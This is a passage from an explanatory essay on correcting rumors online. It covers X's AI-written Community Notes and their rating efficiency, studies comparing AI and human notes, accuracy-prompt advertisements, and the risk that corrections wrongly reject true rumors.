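Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the code requires signatories to forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata. That would be hard to enforce against somebody who takes a screenshot. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on November 18, includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but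 not xAI or X. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law, and can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

AI now writes many of the corrections on X, as well as some of the errors. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. By June 2026, one AI program, the Community Writer, was writing 52 percent of all displayed notes. That figure comes from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and develops Grok.

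The program starts with posts that users have questioned, for example by asking "@grok is this true?" One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After submitting a note, the program monitors its ratings and deletes it if it seems likely to fail.

One of the filters addresses Grok's trouble with pictures by comparing the post with screenshots of the pages the draft cites. If the draft claims a picture is from an earlier event, the cited page must show exactly the same picture. A filter like this would probably have caught the unrelated broadcast that Grok cited for the Minab video.

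The Community Writer needs relatively little of the volunteers' time. It produced 52 percent of displayed notes but used 22 percent of all ratings, which is 3.8 times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined ((52/22) / (48/78) ≈ 3.8). Part of this advantage comes from deleting poor notes before they collect many ratings. X displayed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived, though other changes during that year may have contributed.

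A believer who scrolls through doubtful posts will still see few corrections. The largest pool of questioned posts contained about 683,000 in four weeks. The program drafted notes for about 77,000 of these, submitted notes on about 9,000 and got them displayed on 946. Some of the other posts received notes by another route, and many needed none.

A note's effect also depends on when it appears. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after X attached a note. At that rate, a note that appears when a post has received 80 percent of the reposts it would otherwise get would prevent about 9 percent of the total (0.20 × 0.46). A note that appears at the halfway point would prevent 23 percent. The Community Writer was faster than the other writers on 60 percent of the posts where both proposed a note. But the median post was already three hours old when it entered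 the largest pool, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, which contains the posts with the most requests.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer on X, with ratings from real users rather than paid volunteers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the AI writer published 1,614 notes, which X labeled as AI-written. These scored higher than 1,332 human notes, based on ratings from 42,521 people. Because AI notes usually arrived later, the researchers also compared notes on the same post using only people who had rated all of them. The AI notes again scored higher.

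The advantage of AI notes over human notes varied with raters' politics. In one version of the analysis, which scored ratings from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The notes' sources may partly explain this difference. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of human notes, while human writers relied much more on posts on X. Right-leaning raters are not necessarily distrustful, but people who reject established news outlets may not welcome a correction that cites one.

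Raters liked the AI notes most on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. On posts about AI-generated content, AI notes had little or no advantage over human ones, so they may not help much when people dispute whether a video is real. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary more often than human notes (36.6 percent against 25.7), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. People who already dislike fact-checking can mock these mistakes.

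Li and Bakker measured whether raters found the notes helpful, not whether believers changed their minds. Notes could reach people whom a debunking chatbot would miss, because readers see them without agreeing to a conversation. In the experiments on debunking, one tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue. A note is much shorter than such a message and addresses a post instead of one person's reasons for believing it, so it probably changes beliefs less.

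### Corrections from the chatbot's maker and from insiders

The company behind a chatbot can correct some errors more directly than anyone else. xAI could have found the roughly 106 replies in which Grok confirmed the fake airport video as real and posted a correction under each one. A correction from Grok might persuade someone who had trusted its first answer, but others would suspect that xAI had dictated the new answer. People who had seen only a screenshot of the original reply would not see the correction.

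Community members can correct a false claim in places a company cannot reach. The woman who posted ChatGPT's false answer about the National Guard photographs later corrected it, and nobody could accuse her of having defended Gavin Newsom from the start. But an insider who corrects a rumor in a closer-knit group may lose friends, and one recruited by an outside organization could lose the group's trust if members found out.

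Research on trusted messengers gives this idea some indirect support. Glauser cites a study by Martel and colleagues in which people generally preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople, but could find a jury of laypeople equally or more trustworthy if it was large, politically balanced and had discussed the case. The study measured trust in the judges, not acceptance of an unwelcome verdict. In Nigeria, people who saw celebrity videos against ethnic hatred were less likely to share hateful posts on Twitter. They also tended to spend less time there, which gives a platform a financial reason not to show such videos.

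Platforms can also ask people to think about accuracy without judging any claim themselves. Researchers led by Hause Lin ran such advertisements on Facebook and Twitter. In the Facebook study, which involved 33 million users, the sharing of misinformation fell by 2.6 percent among people who had shared some before. On Twitter, the reduction was up to 6.3 percent. The Facebook figure covers only the hour after people saw the advertisement, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

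Such a small effect can matter if a rumor is close to dying out. When a rumor's reproduction number (R) is below 1, one post leads to a total of 1 / (1 − R) posts, including itself. At an R of 0.95, that is 20 posts. A 2.6 percent drop in sharing lowers R to about 0.925 and the total to about 13. At an R of 0.2, the total hardly changes, and at an R of 2, the rumor keeps growing. The advertisements would therefore do little to stop a popular rumor in a committed group. But they don't tell anyone what to believe, so distrustful people have less to object to.

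### When the rumor is true

Any system that corrects rumors will sometimes reject a true one. If a company is hiding pollution, labeling the rumor false could delay a warning that people need. When the truth comes out, the mistake will also confirm the community's belief that those in charge protect one another. Faster and more prominent corrections would make such a mistake worse.

Accurate corrections can also cause harm. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which fact checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but also made accurate information less credible. In another experiment, warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. A review of 67 articles reporting experiments found that people are worse at recognizing true news than false news. Members of a low-trust community may need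 help believing accurate reports at least as much as doubting rumors.

Mistaken corrections may not be rare. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, X displayed a critical note on 1.6 percent of those rated true and 7.0 percent of those rated false. By these figures, about one in five displayed notes appeared under a post that Grok had rated true. Not all of these notes were mistaken, since Grok was sometimes wrong and 37.4 percent of the notes objected to framing, context or a detail without disputing the central claim.

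One reply to the objection is that a note leaves the post in place, so people can read both and judge for themselves. Notes also require agreement among people with different viewpoints, which makes it harder for one faction to suppress a claim. Both protections make notes easier to defend than deleting posts.

Central control remains a concern. SpaceXAI runs the rating system, makes Grok and operates the program that writes more than half of the displayed notes. If Grok gets a new event wrong, its replies and the notes could repeat the same mistake. Human raters can stop a bad note, and the company publishes the code and most of the data, so outsiders can look for bias. But 42 percent of the posts with displayed notes had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, though some volunteers may simply have stopped writing.

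A fairer system would confirm true rumors as well as correct false ones. Wack and Warren propose that X test displaying confirming notes that meet the same standards as critical ones. Professional fact-checkers could also confirm more claims. Across 39 organizations, only 8 percent of verdicts were "true," but the figure was 73.7 percent at Wisconsin Watch, a news organization that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no. Evidence also suggests that people are more willing to engage with a fact check that confirms a claim than with one that refutes it. A distrustful group may be more willing to listen to corrections from a source that has sometimes confirmed the group's claims.

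Some rumors cannot be confirmed or refuted yet. In the invented town, a note calling the outbreak story false would be wrong if there were an outbreak. A note reading "The water company had not explained the smell by noon on Tuesday" would be accurate either way and would give residents a reason to press the company for an answer.
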